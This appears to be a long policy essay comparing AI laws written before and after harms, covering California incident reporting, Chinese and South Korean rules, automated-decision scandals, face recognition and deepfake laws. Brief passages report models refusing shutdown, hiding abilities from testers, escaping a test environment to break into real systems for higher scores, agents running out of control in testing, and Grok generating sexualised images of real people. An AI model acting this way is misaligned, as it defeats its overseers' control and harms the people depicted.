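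Regular reports on unreleased models would help too, but a developer that has to report only what its risk assessments find has a reason to skip the assessments or do them badly. Arnold and Llerena therefore propose minimum requirements for these assessments. California's rule on internal use has this weakness because it requires developers to summarise their assessments but sets no standard for carrying them out.

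Besides updating the list of reportable events, regulators would need the power to investigate. A short report could not have answered the most important questions in July, such as how difficult the escape was, how quickly OpenAI noticed it and whether there had been earlier signs. The independent study did not answer all of them either. OpenAI limited METR and Redwood to the 18 days from 26 June to 13 July, and they agreed not to examine how well its safeguards and its own investigation had worked. A public investigator would not have to accept such terms. But Bonta already has subpoena power and says OpenAI thwarted him, so the penalty for not cooperating also matters.

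The case against wider reporting is serious. California's emergency office told Mission Local that SB 53 was not meant to make AI companies report all their security incidents. Some incidents have mundane causes. In a test run by the evaluation company Irregular, a setup mistake connected OpenAI models to the internet, and a fictional target happened to share its name with a real domain. If a developer can lose control of agents more than 80 times during testing, requiring a full description of every case could make the few important ones hard to find.

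Reporting can also take engineers away from responding to an ongoing attack. A company that monitors its models carefully will find more to report than a careless one, so the careless company may look safer. OpenAI published a good deal about its incidents and California sued it anyway, which could make other companies more cautious about disclosure. Arnold and Llerena suggest short notices during an emergency with fuller reports afterwards, confidentiality for trade secrets, and anonymous or combined reports for less urgent events. Combined reports would protect companies that look hard for problems but make it harder to tell which company has the most problems.

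Another objection is that voluntary disclosure already works. Bauer-Kahan conceded at the hearing that what the companies had published was probably more helpful than anything SB 53 would have produced. That is true of the Hugging Face breach, but Hugging Face had announced it before OpenAI did, so OpenAI could hardly have kept it secret for long. The German case became public only because journalists found it. The concern about volume is more convincing and is a reason to keep most reports short.

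Some members of Congress would rather leave this to the federal government, which has more expertise in national security. States are poorly placed to judge a secret model's hacking abilities, and some state laws restrict officials from sharing what companies tell them about internal use. But a federal law could also be narrow. In October, Anthropic circulated a draft bill that would require registered evaluators to report imminent risks within 72 hours and would displace SB 53. According to Lau and colleagues, the draft would let the government ask a court to block a model only if a catastrophe was foreseeable and imminent. Its thresholds for casualties and damage were almost the same as those that kept the Hugging Face breach out of California's law. After criticism from safety advocates, Anthropic said it would reconsider the thresholds.

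## China and South Korea: early general rules, revised as problems appear

The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) writes most of the country's AI rules, usually with several ministries, and can revise them without a legislative vote. In California, only the legislature can amend the definition that excluded the Hugging Face breach from SB 53, so the state's emergency office could not change it.

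### How the regulator makes rules

The CAC usually regulates one kind of service at a time, such as news feeds or chatbots. It publishes a draft, takes comments for about a month and issues a final version some months later. When a problem persists or a new product appears, it adds another rule and reuses parts of the earlier ones. In *Tracing the Roots of China's AI Regulations*, Sheehan (2024) finds that academics, journalists and bureaucrats all influenced the texts, which makes the process less top-down than outsiders tend to assume.

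| Measure | Draft | Signed | In force | Class |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Recommendation algorithms | August 2021 | December 2021 | March 2022 | Mostly reactive |
| Deep synthesis (AI-made or AI-altered media) | January 2022 | November 2022 | January 2023 | Reactive, except for generated text |
| Generative AI | April 2023 | July 2023 | August 2023 | Mostly anticipatory |
| Labelling of AI content | September 2024 | March 2025 | September 2025 | Reactive |

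The EU's AI Act, by contrast, took more than three years. China has no such general law. Caixin's *中国将加快推进人工智能基础性综合性立法* (2026) reports that an official promised on 3 November to speed up work on a comprehensive statute. China's legislature has listed an AI law for review three years in a row, according to Zhang's *What do China's plans for 'comprehensive' new AI law mean*.

### From delivery riders to chatbots

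In September 2020, a Chinese magazine reported that food delivery platforms' algorithms kept shortening the time allowed for each order. Riders sped and ran red lights to avoid penalties, and some were hurt. The article spread widely. *How Food Delivery Workers Shaped Chinese Algorithm Regulations* (Sheehan and Du, 2022) uses the case to show how public concern influenced the CAC's rules on recommendation algorithms.

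China's rules on recommendation algorithms define "recommendation" broadly enough to include software that assigns work. Platforms must take workers' rights into account when their algorithms set pay, hours and orders. Users must be able to switch off personalised recommendations, and companies may not use people's habits to charge them unreasonably different prices.

The CAC's official explanation cited price discrimination and addictive design, so the clauses on those subjects are reactive. The explanation did not mention the riders, but their clause is almost certainly reactive too, because it closely fits their complaint and has little to do with the rest of the rule. The clause is also vague, since it sets no minimum delivery time. In late 2024, the CAC and other agencies ran a campaign against abusive algorithms, and overly tight delivery times were still among its targets.

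The deep-synthesis provisions cover media that AI generates or alters. Face-swapping apps had become popular in China in 2019, and the CAC said that criminals had since used the technology for fraud and defamation. In response, the provisions require companies to label content that could mislead the public and to make sure that anyone whose face or voice is edited has consented.

However, the provisions also cover text, including chatbot answers. This part was anticipatory, because the CAC signed them on 25 November 2022, five days before OpenAI released ChatGPT, when hardly anyone had reported harm from generated text. Police in Gansu province cited the provisions as early as May 2023, when they detained a man accused of using ChatGPT to write false reports of a fatal train crash.

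The generative AI measures were a response to a new product more than to an injury. The CAC published its draft less than a month after the Chinese company Baidu presented its rival to ChatGPT, and it named no harm in the draft. When it released the final version, the CAC mentioned false information, privacy violations and bias. But it had loosened the rules since the draft, so these problems do not explain the changes.

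| Subject | April 2023 draft | July 2023 final text |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Research and in-house use | No clear exemption | Exempt if the public in mainland China cannot use the service |
| Accuracy | Generated content must be true and accurate | Providers must take effective measures to improve accuracy |
| Training data | Providers must guarantee that it is true, accurate, objective and diverse | Providers must take effective measures to improve these qualities |
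| Prohibited output | Retrain the model within three months to prevent a repeat | Stop it promptly and correct the model, with no fixed deadline |
| Fines | Up to 100,000 yuan (about $14,000) | No amount; other laws apply |
| Political content | Must reflect "core socialist values" | Must uphold "core socialist values" |

The draft's accuracy rule was impossible to meet because every language model sometimes produces false statements. Companies and academics objected, and the CAC removed the rule within three months.

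The 2025 labelling rules corrected a different weakness. The deep-synthesis provisions had required labels but gave little detail about them. Companies must now add a label that people can see or hear, and a hidden one in the file's data that identifies the provider. Social media platforms must check for the hidden label and warn users when they find it. If they find none but detect signs of AI, they must mark the content as suspected AI-generated material. The rules are reactive because the CAC justified them by pointing to misuse and the spread of false information, although it cited a practice rather than a single event. China Briefing's *2026 AI Regulations in China* (2026) names the labelling duties as a main reason enforcement intensified in 2026.

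### The AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0

China has also issued guidance on more speculative risks. In September 2026, *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) replaced a version from a year earlier. TC260, the national cybersecurity standards committee, produced it under the CAC's guidance.

The framework sorts risks into flaws in AI itself, dangers in its use, and wider effects on society. The legal scholar Wen Yuheng says in China Daily's *Safety framework covering AI agent risks necessary* (2026) that the new version pays closer attention to agents and to "embodied" AI such as robots. For agents, TC260 lists stolen credentials, misunderstood goals, tampered tools and corrupted memory, and adds an appendix on managing such risks. TC260 also warns that self-improving AI could develop faster than people can foresee or control.

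One passage describes models that refused to shut down or hid their abilities from testers. It adds that models had escaped a test environment and broken into real outside systems to improve their scores. TC260 names no company, but the escape closely matches the Hugging Face breach, which had become public two months earlier. TC260 wrote this passage in response to incidents, but it probably would have covered agents anyway, because it updates the framework every September and companies were already selling agents widely.

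The framework is not binding, but Wen calls it a benchmark that regulators may follow when they oversee AI products. An earlier TC260 document, published in February 2024, became nearly compulsory. It set out tests for generative AI services, and regulators used it to decide which services to register. Public chatbots generally cannot launch without registration. If the CAC treats the agent appendix the same way, Chinese developers will have duties concerning runaway agents without any new law.

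### Political speech as a harm

The 2024 tests also show what Chinese regulators mean by safety. A chatbot had to refuse at least 95% of a set of questions that it should not answer, and no more than 5% of a second set. The second set included questions about China's political system, so a developer could not pass by blocking politics altogether. The document's list of risks began with content that violates core socialist values, including calls to overthrow the state, and put discrimination and breaches of privacy further down.

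Political control was an aim from the beginning. Sheehan traces the recommendation rules partly to the Communist Party's concern about Toutiao, a news app that used an algorithm instead of an editor to choose what millions of people read. The final rules require platforms to promote "mainstream values".

The classes in the first table depend on what counts as a harm. In 2017, the internet company Tencent removed a chatbot that had reportedly answered "no" when a user asked whether it loved the Communist Party. If that answer was a harm, the CAC's rules on generated text were reactive. The table counts only harms that people outside the Chinese government would also recognise, such as fraud or injury. The CAC does not make this distinction, so companies must prevent both fraud and criticism of the Party, often with the same filters.

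### South Korea's AI Basic Act

By contrast, South Korea's parliament merged 19 bills into one AI Basic Act in December 2024, which took effect on 22 January 2026. *South Korea becomes second after EU to fully implement comprehensive AI law* (Yoo, 2026) describes a system meant to promote the industry as well as regulate it. *A window into South Korea's AI Basic Act* (Eichen) explains that the duties fall into three groups.

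- *Transparency.* Companies must tell people in advance when a product uses generative or "high-impact" AI, and clearly label output that is hard to distinguish from reality.
- *Safety of the largest models.* Developers must identify, assess and reduce risks throughout a model's life. The threshold is 10^26 operations, the same as California's, and the model must also meet other conditions.
- *High-impact uses.* In fields such as health care, hiring and lending, companies must manage risks, protect users and provide human oversight.

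The safety duties are anticipatory, but the labelling duty is harder to classify. The Stimson Center's *South Korea's AI Basic Act* discusses sexual deepfakes, many of them of underage girls, among the social risks behind the act. Yet a label does little for the victim of such an image, and parliament had already responded to that scandal with a separate criminal law in 2024. Labelling was also a standard part of AI bills elsewhere by then, so the act would probably have included it without the scandal.

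The maximum fine under South Korea's AI Basic Act is 30 million won, or about $20,400. Some foreign companies, such as those with at least 1 trillion won in revenue the previous year, must appoint a representative in South Korea, according to the US International Trade Administration. For a company with revenue of 1 trillion won, the maximum fine is 0.003% of annual revenue. Cooley's *South Korea's AI Basic Act* (2026) lists disobeying a corrective order among the grounds for a fine, so a company that neglects its safety duties mainly risks receiving such an order.

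The science ministry has announced a grace period of at least a year, during which it will generally neither impose these fines nor investigate companies. Chambers' *Recent Regulatory Trends in AI Industry* notes an exception for extraordinary circumstances, which the ministry has explained as cases such as deaths or human rights violations. For now, the ministry will therefore enforce this preventive law mainly after harm has occurred.

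IAPP's *South Korea's AI act designed to be all roar, no bite* quotes ministry documents that liken the grace period to a "regulatory moratorium", and argues that the ministry also used its implementing decree to narrow the act's reach. The ministry defends the grace period by saying that companies, especially start-ups, need time to adapt. That is a reasonable argument for suspending fines but a weaker one for suspending investigations, which would have shown the ministry which duties were unclear.

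Parliament first amended the act before it took effect. *South Korea AI Basic Act amendment approved* (Yoo, 2025) reports that the changes reorganised the presidential AI committee, increased support for innovation and added preparations for artificial general intelligence (AI that could match people at most tasks). The ministry also planned a task force to review the act from February 2026. The grace period could end as early as 22 January 2027, but the ministry has promised only a minimum length, so companies cannot be sure when enforcement will begin.

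### What quick revision gains and costs

The Chinese method is good at correcting mistakes. The CAC dropped an impossible accuracy rule in three months, while EU legislators still had not changed the AI Act's definition of a serious incident two years after critics pointed out its flaws. Narrow rules also let officials learn from one product before they regulate the next. *AI governance calls for effective legislation* (2026), a China Daily article by two Chinese legal scholars, defends starting with narrow rules, arguing that a general law written too early would have been too vague for industries with very different risks. Collingridge's advice to prefer decisions that are easy to reverse also supports this approach.

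But revising rules quickly helps only if the regulator hears from the people they affect. The 2023 revisions mostly removed burdens that companies had complained about. Users who wanted to discuss forbidden subjects had no comparable influence, and the political requirements stayed in place. No one in China could openly publish a study showing that political criticism by chatbots does no damage, whereas American scientists could publish their tests of the dangers of recombinant DNA.

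Companies also find it hard to know what they must do. A service has to register if it can influence public opinion or "mobilise" society, which could describe almost any popular app. Companies have to keep track of drafts, final rules, technical standards and enforcement campaigns, and the standards may matter more than the rules. Large companies can manage this by staying in close contact with officials, which is harder for small or foreign ones.

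The most serious drawback is the lack of limits on the state. The CAC is also an office of the Communist Party, and Chinese courts cannot strike down such rules. The CAC can fix a bad definition in three months, but it can expand a ban on speech just as quickly. South Korea's ministry has some of the same freedom, since it suspended most enforcement without a vote, but it cannot ban new categories of speech by decree.

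The two scholars want China to move its algorithm registration rules into higher-level law when the time is right, to give the rules more authority and make them easier to enforce. This would address a real weakness, because Chinese law lets agencies set only small fines in their own rules. It would also make the rules slower to change, and it would restrain the CAC only if the legislature wrote limits on the regulator into the statute.

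## Automated decisions and face recognition: early rules, and scandals they did not prevent

Rules on automated decisions are much older than the Chinese and South Korean rules on AI. In March 1974, the newspaper *Le Monde* reported that the French government planned to link its files on citizens through a single identification number. The outcry over this project, known as SAFARI, led to a data protection law in January 1978. One article of the law barred courts from basing any judgment of a person's behaviour on a computer profile of their character. It allowed public authorities and companies to consult such a profile, but not to base a decision on it alone.

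The article appears to be anticipatory. SAFARI was a plan that alarmed people, not a system that had hurt anyone.

### A right to a human decision

The European Union adopted a similar rule in 1995 and carried it over into Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since May 2018. Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based "solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly serious effects on them. The exceptions are decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by law, or made with the person's explicit consent. In the contract and consent cases, the person can still demand that a human look at the case and contest the result.

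The word "solely" leaves a gap in the rule. Suppose a bank's software rejects a loan application and a clerk confirms the rejection after a few seconds. European regulators say such token involvement does not count as a human decision, but the applicant cannot know how long the clerk looked. In December 2023, almost 46 years after the French law, the EU's Court of Justice closed part of this gap in a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA. It held that producing a credit score is itself an automated decision if the lender relies heavily on the score.

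### Illinois and the bankrupt fingerprint company

Pay By Touch, a company that let shoppers pay with a fingerprint, went bankrupt in late 2007. Its customers in Illinois supermarkets did not know who would end up with their fingerprints and financial details. A sponsor of the state's Biometric Information Privacy Act mentioned their situation in debate, and the act became law in October 2008. Nobody had reported any misuse of the data, so the bankruptcy was a near miss and the act is anticipatory.

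In Illinois, a company must get written consent before it collects a fingerprint, a voiceprint or a scan of someone's face or hand. It may not sell the data. People can sue for $1,000 per violation, or $5,000 if the company acted intentionally or recklessly. In 2019 the state's supreme court ruled that they can sue without showing any injury beyond the violation itself.

The act has remained effective against technology its drafters had not seen. Facebook paid $650 million to settle a lawsuit over software that suggested names for faces in photos, which it introduced two years after the act passed. In 2022, Clearview AI agreed to stop selling access to its face database to most private companies in the United States.

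The drafters were less careful about how the damages would add up. In 2023, the state's supreme court ruled that every scan was a separate violation, and the hamburger chain White Castle estimated that it could owe its employees $17 billion for fingerprint scans at work. In 2024, legislators limited the damages to one award per person but kept the right to sue. That right probably explains much of the difference from Article 22, as does the simpler test, because a missing consent form is far easier to prove than a clerk's lack of attention.

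### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

From about 2005 to 2019, the Dutch tax authority wrongly accused parents of fraud or made them repay far more in childcare benefits than their mistakes warranted. By 2025, the government had recognised more than 40,000 parents as victims. Many had fallen deep into debt, and some had lost their homes.

From 2013, the authority used a self-learning program to score benefit claims for risk. One of its inputs was whether the applicant had Dutch nationality. Officials reviewed the claims with the highest scores, but the program did not show them why it had picked a claim. They could stop the payments and ask for proof. If a parent had made a small error, such as not paying part of their own contribution to childcare costs, the authority could reclaim the benefit for the whole year, which often came to tens of thousands of euros.

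The software helped to select the victims, but the debts were so large because the authority applied benefits law on an all-or-nothing basis, which the highest administrative court upheld until October 2019. The political pressure that contributed to the harm was partly a reaction to an earlier scandal. In 2013, journalists reported that gangs had brought Bulgarians to the Netherlands to claim benefits they were not entitled to, and parliament demanded tougher checks.

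The Netherlands already had laws against discrimination, and its privacy law had restricted fully automated decisions since 2001. The restriction was of little use because an official was involved after the score was produced, so the decisions were not fully automated. Parents did not know they had a score, so they had little chance to complain that it was discriminatory. The data protection authority found the use of nationality unlawful in July 2020 and fined the tax authority €2.75 million in December 2021, long after most of the damage had occurred.

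Existing law worked better when organisations with lawyers used it. Campaign groups challenged SyRI, another Dutch system for detecting welfare fraud, and in February 2020 a court in The Hague stopped it because it violated the right to private life.

A parliamentary inquiry published its report on the benefits scandal in December 2020, and the cabinet resigned the next month. The government offered each recognised victim at least €30,000. Parliament added a hardship clause to benefits law, and the data protection authority gained a department to oversee algorithms. The government opened a public register of its algorithms in 2022, but the law did not require agencies to use it. The government has repeatedly postponed the largest reform, which would replace the benefit with direct payments to childcare providers so that parents would no longer face repayment claims.

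### Robodebt

Australia's Robodebt scheme relied on simple arithmetic, not machine learning, as the law firm Hall & Wilcox's *Automated decision-making* explains. The government averaged a person's annual income from tax records and compared the result with what the person had reported while receiving benefits.

Suppose a woman is unemployed for the first half of the year, receives benefits and truthfully reports no income. She then finds a job and earns A$26,000 in the second half. Averaged over the year's 26 fortnights, that is A$1,000 each, so she appears to have hidden A$1,000 in every fortnight she was on benefits. The government would send her a debt notice, and she would have to disprove the debt, perhaps with payslips several years old.

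By late 2016, the government was sending more than 20,000 notices a week, according to the Law Society Journal. The scheme affected about 453,000 people, and media reports linked it to several suicides. The Australian Greens' *Robodebt*, a political party's account, cites an official finding that the scheme cost the government a net A$565 million, although it was meant to save money.

Robodebt was illegal under existing law because it broke the income rules in the Social Security Act, as a summary by the financial regulator APRA (2024) notes. The government had reason to know this from the beginning, according to Schneider's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform*.

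Several safeguards failed. Members of an appeals tribunal ruled against averaged debts, but the government did not appeal, so no higher court had to decide whether the method was lawful. The tribunal did not publish these first-level rulings, so other recipients could not learn from them. According to *RoboDebt Royal Commission Findings*, on the law blog barnoldlaw (2023), the official inquiry made damning comments about the offices of the ombudsman and the information commissioner. The government did not concede in court until November 2019. In its later response to the inquiry, the Australian Government said most victims had received their notices after early 2017, when the scheme's probable illegality was already apparent.

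The inquiry, a royal commission, found in July 2023 that removing people from the process was a key factor in the harm, according to IDM's *Robodebt report highlights automation risk*. A rule like Article 22 might therefore have helped in Australia, which had no such rule. But the Dutch case shows that having a person in the process is not enough if they cannot see the reasons for a score or have orders to be strict.

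The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme's *Report* (2023) lists 57 recommendations. The government counted 56 and accepted them all, at least in principle. It did not adopt the remaining proposal, to repeal a secrecy rule for cabinet documents. Most recommendations required no legislation, according to Hamilton (2023) of Australia's Parliamentary Library. Parliament did restore an expert council on administrative law in 2024.

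In two recommendations on automated decisions in general, the commission asked the government to consider creating a common legal framework, with clear routes to review and published algorithms, and a body to audit such systems. The government promised only to consider both (iTnews, *Gov considers automated decision-making laws*). In July 2026, a framework was still on a list of priorities (Carolino, 2026, *Australia lists consumer protection and a digital duty of care*). In September, the independent member of parliament Kate Chaney introduced her own bill, which would require agencies to assess risks and explain automated decisions (parliamentary tracker OPAX, 2026, *Automated Decision-Making (Safeguards and Transparency) Bill 2026*).

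In both countries, the scandal led to compensation and to changes that ministers could make themselves. General limits on automation were slower, probably because they would also restrict future governments and because few voters would notice their absence.

### New York City's hiring law

No scandal like Robodebt prompted New York City's Local Law 144. City council member Laurie Cumbo introduced it in early 2020. *Null Compliance* (2024), a study of the law's effects, traces it to a longer campaign to open up the city government's own algorithms. Consumer Reports' *New Research* mentions, among other concerns, an interview app that gave a reporter 6 out of 9 for English although she had answered only in German, but that test dates from 2021, too late to have prompted the bill. Researchers and journalists had already reported bias in hiring software by 2020, but without evidence that the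 sponsors relied on a particular harm, it is unclear whether the law belongs with rules written before harms occurred or with those written after incidents.

New York City's council passed Local Law 144 in late 2021, and enforcement began in July 2023 after two delays. Employers that use certain automated tools for hiring or promotion must have an independent auditor check them for bias every year, publish a summary of the results and notify candidates. The auditor divides each group's selection rate by the highest group's rate. If a tool selects 50% of men and 35% of women, the ratio for women is 0.7. American regulators have long treated a ratio below 0.8 as a warning sign of discrimination, but the law sets no minimum, so an employer can comply even if its published ratio is far below 0.8.

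An employer can also decide that the law does not apply to its tool. A tool is covered only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives it more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule other conclusions. Two employers using identical software can therefore have different duties, depending on how they describe their hiring process.

For *Null Compliance*, 155 student investigators looked for evidence of compliance at 391 employers and found 18 audits and 13 notices. The other employers did not necessarily break the law, because some may not use such tools and others may have decided that theirs are exempt. An outsider cannot tell which explanation applies, a situation the study calls "null compliance." Nearly all the published audits reported ratios above 0.8. Employers with worse results have good reason not to publish them, since a bad audit could help a rejected applicant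 sue under federal discrimination law.

In December 2025, New York State's comptroller called New York City's enforcement of its AI hiring law "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). The city relied on complaints, but when state auditors made test calls about hiring tools to its hotline, 75% never reached the responsible department. That department had examined 32 companies' published audits and found one problem, while the state auditors found at least 17 possible violations in the same documents. The department has agreed to most of the recommended changes.

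### Colorado's AI Act

Colorado tried to regulate discrimination itself. Its law, SB 24-205, covered AI used in important decisions in areas such as jobs, housing, lending and health care, much like the EU AI Act's high-risk duties. Governor Jared Polis signed it in May 2024, but in a letter quoted by The Colorado Sun (2024) he worried about its effect on an industry "fueling critical technological advancements". Bloomberg Government's *Sweeping Colorado AI Bill Signed by Governor as He Urges Changes* (2024) reports that he asked for the provisions to be fine-tuned before they took effect.

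That gave opponents almost two years to change the law before it took effect. Attempts to amend it failed in 2025, but legislators postponed its start from February to 30 June 2026. In April 2026, Elon Musk's company xAI challenged the law in court, and the US Justice Department sought to join the case. The legal news site LawFuel reports that a judge then suspended enforcement at the parties' joint request.

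Legislators introduced a replacement, SB 26-189, on 1 May. The Senate passed it 34 to 1 and the House 57 to 6, and Polis signed it on 14 May. Colorado General Assembly's *Automated Decision-Making Technology* (2026) sets out the new duties, and the campaign group EPIC's *Colorado Legislature Again Amends Landmark AI Law* (2026) lists what legislators removed.

| Subject | 2024 act | 2026 act |
| --- | --- | --- |
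| Preventing discrimination | Developers and users of the AI must take reasonable care | No separate duty; existing discrimination law applies |
| Checks by companies that use the AI | Risk-management programme and impact assessments | None required |
| Reports to the attorney general | Required | Not required |
| After an unfavourable decision | Notice and a chance to appeal | Explanation within 30 days, correction of wrong data, and human review |
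| Enforcement | Attorney general | Attorney general, who until 2030 must first allow 60 days to fix a violation that can be fixed |
| Start | February 2026, then 30 June 2026; never took effect | 1 January 2027 |

Legislators thus removed the duties to look for discrimination in advance but kept the rights that apply once a person has been turned down. This is a serious loss because discrimination usually shows up only when many decisions are compared. A rejected applicant sees only one, a difficulty the Dutch parents also faced.

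However, the new act covers more decisions that involve a human than Article 22 or Local Law 144 does. According to *A view from DC* (Zweifel-Keegan, 2026), it applies when the software's output is more than a trivial factor in the decision and affects the outcome. A company cannot avoid the act by having a clerk confirm the result. A similar threshold would probably have covered the Dutch risk scores.

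Even the narrower act may start slowly. The attorney general's office has said it will focus on "egregious and intentional violations" while companies adapt. In *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, written for the US Chamber of Commerce, Crenshaw (2026) objects that this promise is not binding and asks that the first duties take effect at least twelve months after the final rules. EPIC and other consumer groups want stronger rules.

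State Senator Robert Rodriguez, who sponsored both acts, told CBS News that he was "maybe a little bit ahead of my time" (*Colorado governor signs new AI regulation bill to replace 2024 law*, 2026). But discrimination by software was already happening in 2024. Rodriguez had research on the general problem but no well-known victim in Colorado whose case would have made repeal embarrassing.

### Face recognition

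In May 2019, San Francisco became the first American city to ban its own departments, including the police, from using face recognition. Supporters could cite studies showing that the software made more mistakes with women and people with darker skin, but no wrongful arrest in the city. Three months earlier, a New Jersey man, Nijeer Parks, had spent ten days in jail after a false match, but the press did not report his case until late 2020. Given what people knew at the time, the ban was anticipatory, at least as a protection against wrongful arrest.

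The drafters had overlooked that many city employees' phones unlocked by recognising their owner's face, so the city had to amend the ordinance within months. In 2024, *The Washington Post* reported that San Francisco officers had got around the ban by asking other police forces to run face searches for them. The ban stayed in place even when voters loosened other limits on police surveillance that year.

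Virginia and New Orleans kept their bans for a shorter time. Both adopted them after the first reports of a wrongful arrest in Detroit, though neither had a known victim of its own. Starting in July 2021, Virginia barred local police from using face recognition without the legislature's permission. A year later it allowed searches for listed purposes if the software was at least 98% accurate in federal tests and police did not use it for live tracking. New Orleans banned the technology in December 2020. In July 2022, as killings rose, the city council let police use it to investigate violent crimes.

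Supporters of face recognition have focusing events too. A murder that police might solve with a face search has a known victim and a grieving family, but nobody sees the wrongful arrests that a ban prevents. In New Orleans, even the looser rule was not followed. *The Washington Post* found in 2025 that a private camera network had been sending officers live alerts about wanted people, although the ordinance allowed only searches in specific investigations.

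Detroit, by contrast, began with broad use and later tightened its limits. In January 2020, police arrested Robert Williams in front of his wife and daughters on suspicion of stealing watches, and held him for about 30 hours. Software had matched a blurry picture from a shop's security camera to his old driving licence photo. That search took place in March 2019, six months before the city restricted face searches to violent crimes and home invasions, which would have excluded a theft like this.

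After the match, a security contractor who had not seen the theft, only the video, picked Williams out of a set of photos. Her choice added almost no independent evidence, because the software had already selected someone who resembled the thief. Williams sued, and under a settlement in June 2024 the police may no longer arrest someone based only on a face match, or on a match followed directly by a photo line-up. They need other evidence linking the person to the crime, and they must review earlier cases in which they used the technology to obtain arrest warrants.

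San Francisco's drafters could hardly have written the line-up rule in 2019, because they had no investigation showing how a false match leads to an arrest. The settlement is clearly a reaction to harm, and it is more precise than the early bans. It came after at least two other people in Detroit had been wrongly arrested, one of them a woman eight months pregnant. A court can enforce it for four years, until 2028. After that, the police department could try to change its policy.

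## Deepfakes: sexual-image laws after victims, election laws mostly in advance

San Francisco and Detroit regulated the same technology, but the cities and their police forces differ, so comparing their rules shows only a little about the effect of timing. Deepfakes allow a closer comparison because California's governor signed two laws about them on the same day, 3 October 2019. AB 602 let people sue anyone who made and shared a sexual deepfake of them without consent. AB 730 barred people from spreading deceptive audio or video of a candidate in the 60 days before an election, if they meant to hurt the candidate or deceive voters.

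Only AB 602 responded to a harm that already had victims. The company Deeptrace had just counted 14,678 deepfake videos online, 96% of them pornographic, while nobody had recorded a deepfake that disrupted an American election. Legislators had been alarmed by a May 2019 video of Nancy Pelosi, then Speaker of the House, but somebody had used ordinary editing to slow it down and make her sound drunk. Since the video was not a deepfake, AB 730 still counts as anticipatory. Minnesota made a similar pair of rules in a single act in 2023.

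### From actresses to classmates

In late 2017, a Reddit user called "deepfakes" posted pornographic videos altered to show the faces of famous actresses. Virginia responded in 2019 by extending its law against sharing intimate photographs without consent to cover such fakes. Other states followed over the next few years, but Congress did not.

In October 2023, boys at schools in New Jersey and Texas used "nudify" apps to turn classmates' ordinary photos into fake nudes. *A Takedown of the Take It Down Act* (Miers, 2025) traces the federal TAKE IT DOWN Act to these cases and to a June 2024 hearing at which the girls' families asked for action. One of the girls, Elliston Berry, said Snapchat had left the images up for almost nine months, until Senator Ted Cruz's office stepped in. Cruz's bill required platforms to remove such images within 48 hours of a victim's request.

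Sexual deepfakes of the singer Taylor Swift, a much more famous victim, had less effect on Congress. They spread on X in January 2024, and one post drew about 47 million views before it was taken down. Within days, senators introduced the DEFIANCE Act, which would let victims sue. It passed the Senate that July, but the House did not take it up. The president's wife, Melania Trump, supported Cruz's bill, and the House passed it 409 to 2 on 28 April 2025. The president signed it on 19 May, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The TAKE IT DOWN Act* (2025).

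### What the TAKE IT DOWN Act requires

The U.S. Congress' *TAKE IT DOWN Act* (2025) makes it a crime to knowingly publish online a "digital forgery", meaning an intimate image that software created or altered and that a reasonable person could not tell from a real one. If the person shown is an adult, prosecutors must prove four things:

- the person did not consent to publication;
- the person had not voluntarily exposed what the image shows in a public or commercial setting;
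- what the image shows is not a matter of public concern;
- the publisher intended harm, or the image caused it.

The maximum sentence is two years in prison, or three for images of children. For images of children, prosecutors must instead prove an intent to abuse, humiliate, harass or degrade the child, or to arouse someone sexually. Threatening to publish a forgery is also a crime if the threat is meant to intimidate, coerce, extort or distress someone.

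The removal duty covers both real and fake images. The person shown sends the platform a signed request that identifies the image and briefly states a good-faith belief that it is not consensual. The platform must remove the image within 48 hours and make reasonable efforts to find identical copies.

The criminal part applied at once, but platforms had a year to prepare for the removal duty. The FTC began enforcing that duty on 19 May 2026 and opened a website for complaints (FTC, 2026). Orrick's *Nonconsensual Intimate Images Online* (2026) lists warning letters sent to a dozen companies the next day, as well as two arrests in New York under the criminal part. In June, the Justice Department seized websites that had published deepfake nudes of famous women (TechSpot, 2026).

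The dozen companies sold nudify tools. The Act bans publishing the images but not making them or selling software to make them, so the FTC could object only that the companies gave victims no way to request removal. It can seek up to $53,088 per violation. A nudify company that sets up a working request form could stay in business under the Act.

### The argument over removal

Miers agrees that such images do serious harm but calls the Act "a weapon of mass censorship". The Act's exception for matters of public concern appears only in the criminal part, so someone could request the removal of a newspaper's lawful photograph. The Act sets no penalty for a false request and gives the person who posted the image no way to contest it. A platform is immune from lawsuits if it removes a lawful image in good faith, but risks a fine if it leaves up an unlawful one. Platforms have two days to decide,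 so most will presumably remove whatever people report.

The critics also fear political misuse. In March 2025, President Trump told Congress he would use the law himself, saying nobody was treated worse online than he was. The Cyber Civil Rights Initiative, which campaigns for victims, supported the criminal provisions but opposed the removal system as too easy to abuse.

Supporters reply that a victim can't wait for a court while strangers copy the image, and Berry's nine-month wait is strong evidence of this. They add that the duty covers only intimate images, that requests need a signature, and that copyright owners have had a fast removal procedure since 1998. But the 1998 law also lets the person who posted the material object and makes anyone who knowingly lies in a request liable for damages, so the comparison helps critics too. Congress could add both safeguards without extending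 the 48-hour deadline. The duty has applied only since May, so it is still unclear how often platforms remove lawful images.

### South Korea's second attempt

South Korea made it a crime in 2020 to create sexual deepfakes, but prosecutors had to prove that the maker intended to distribute them. In August 2024, journalists reported on groups on the messaging service Telegram, many organised by school or university, whose members traded fake nudes of women and girls they knew. One channel that produced such images had about 220,000 members. Many of the suspects were teenagers.

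Parliament amended the law on 26 September, about a month after the reports. Legislators had seen from the Telegram cases that people were escaping conviction under the 2020 law because prosecutors had to prove an intent to distribute, so they removed that requirement. The maximum sentence for making the images rose from five years to seven, and buying, keeping or watching them can now bring up to three years in prison. The watching offence goes much further than the American Act, which punishes only people who publish such images or threaten to.

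### Grok

In the last days of 2025, users of X found that xAI's chatbot Grok would undress people in photographs on request and post the results publicly. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated that Grok made about three million sexualised images in eleven days, including about 23,000 that appeared to show children.

The American removal duty would not take effect for another four months. It would have covered only part of the material, because many of the images showed people in bikinis or underwear, which the Act does not count as intimate.

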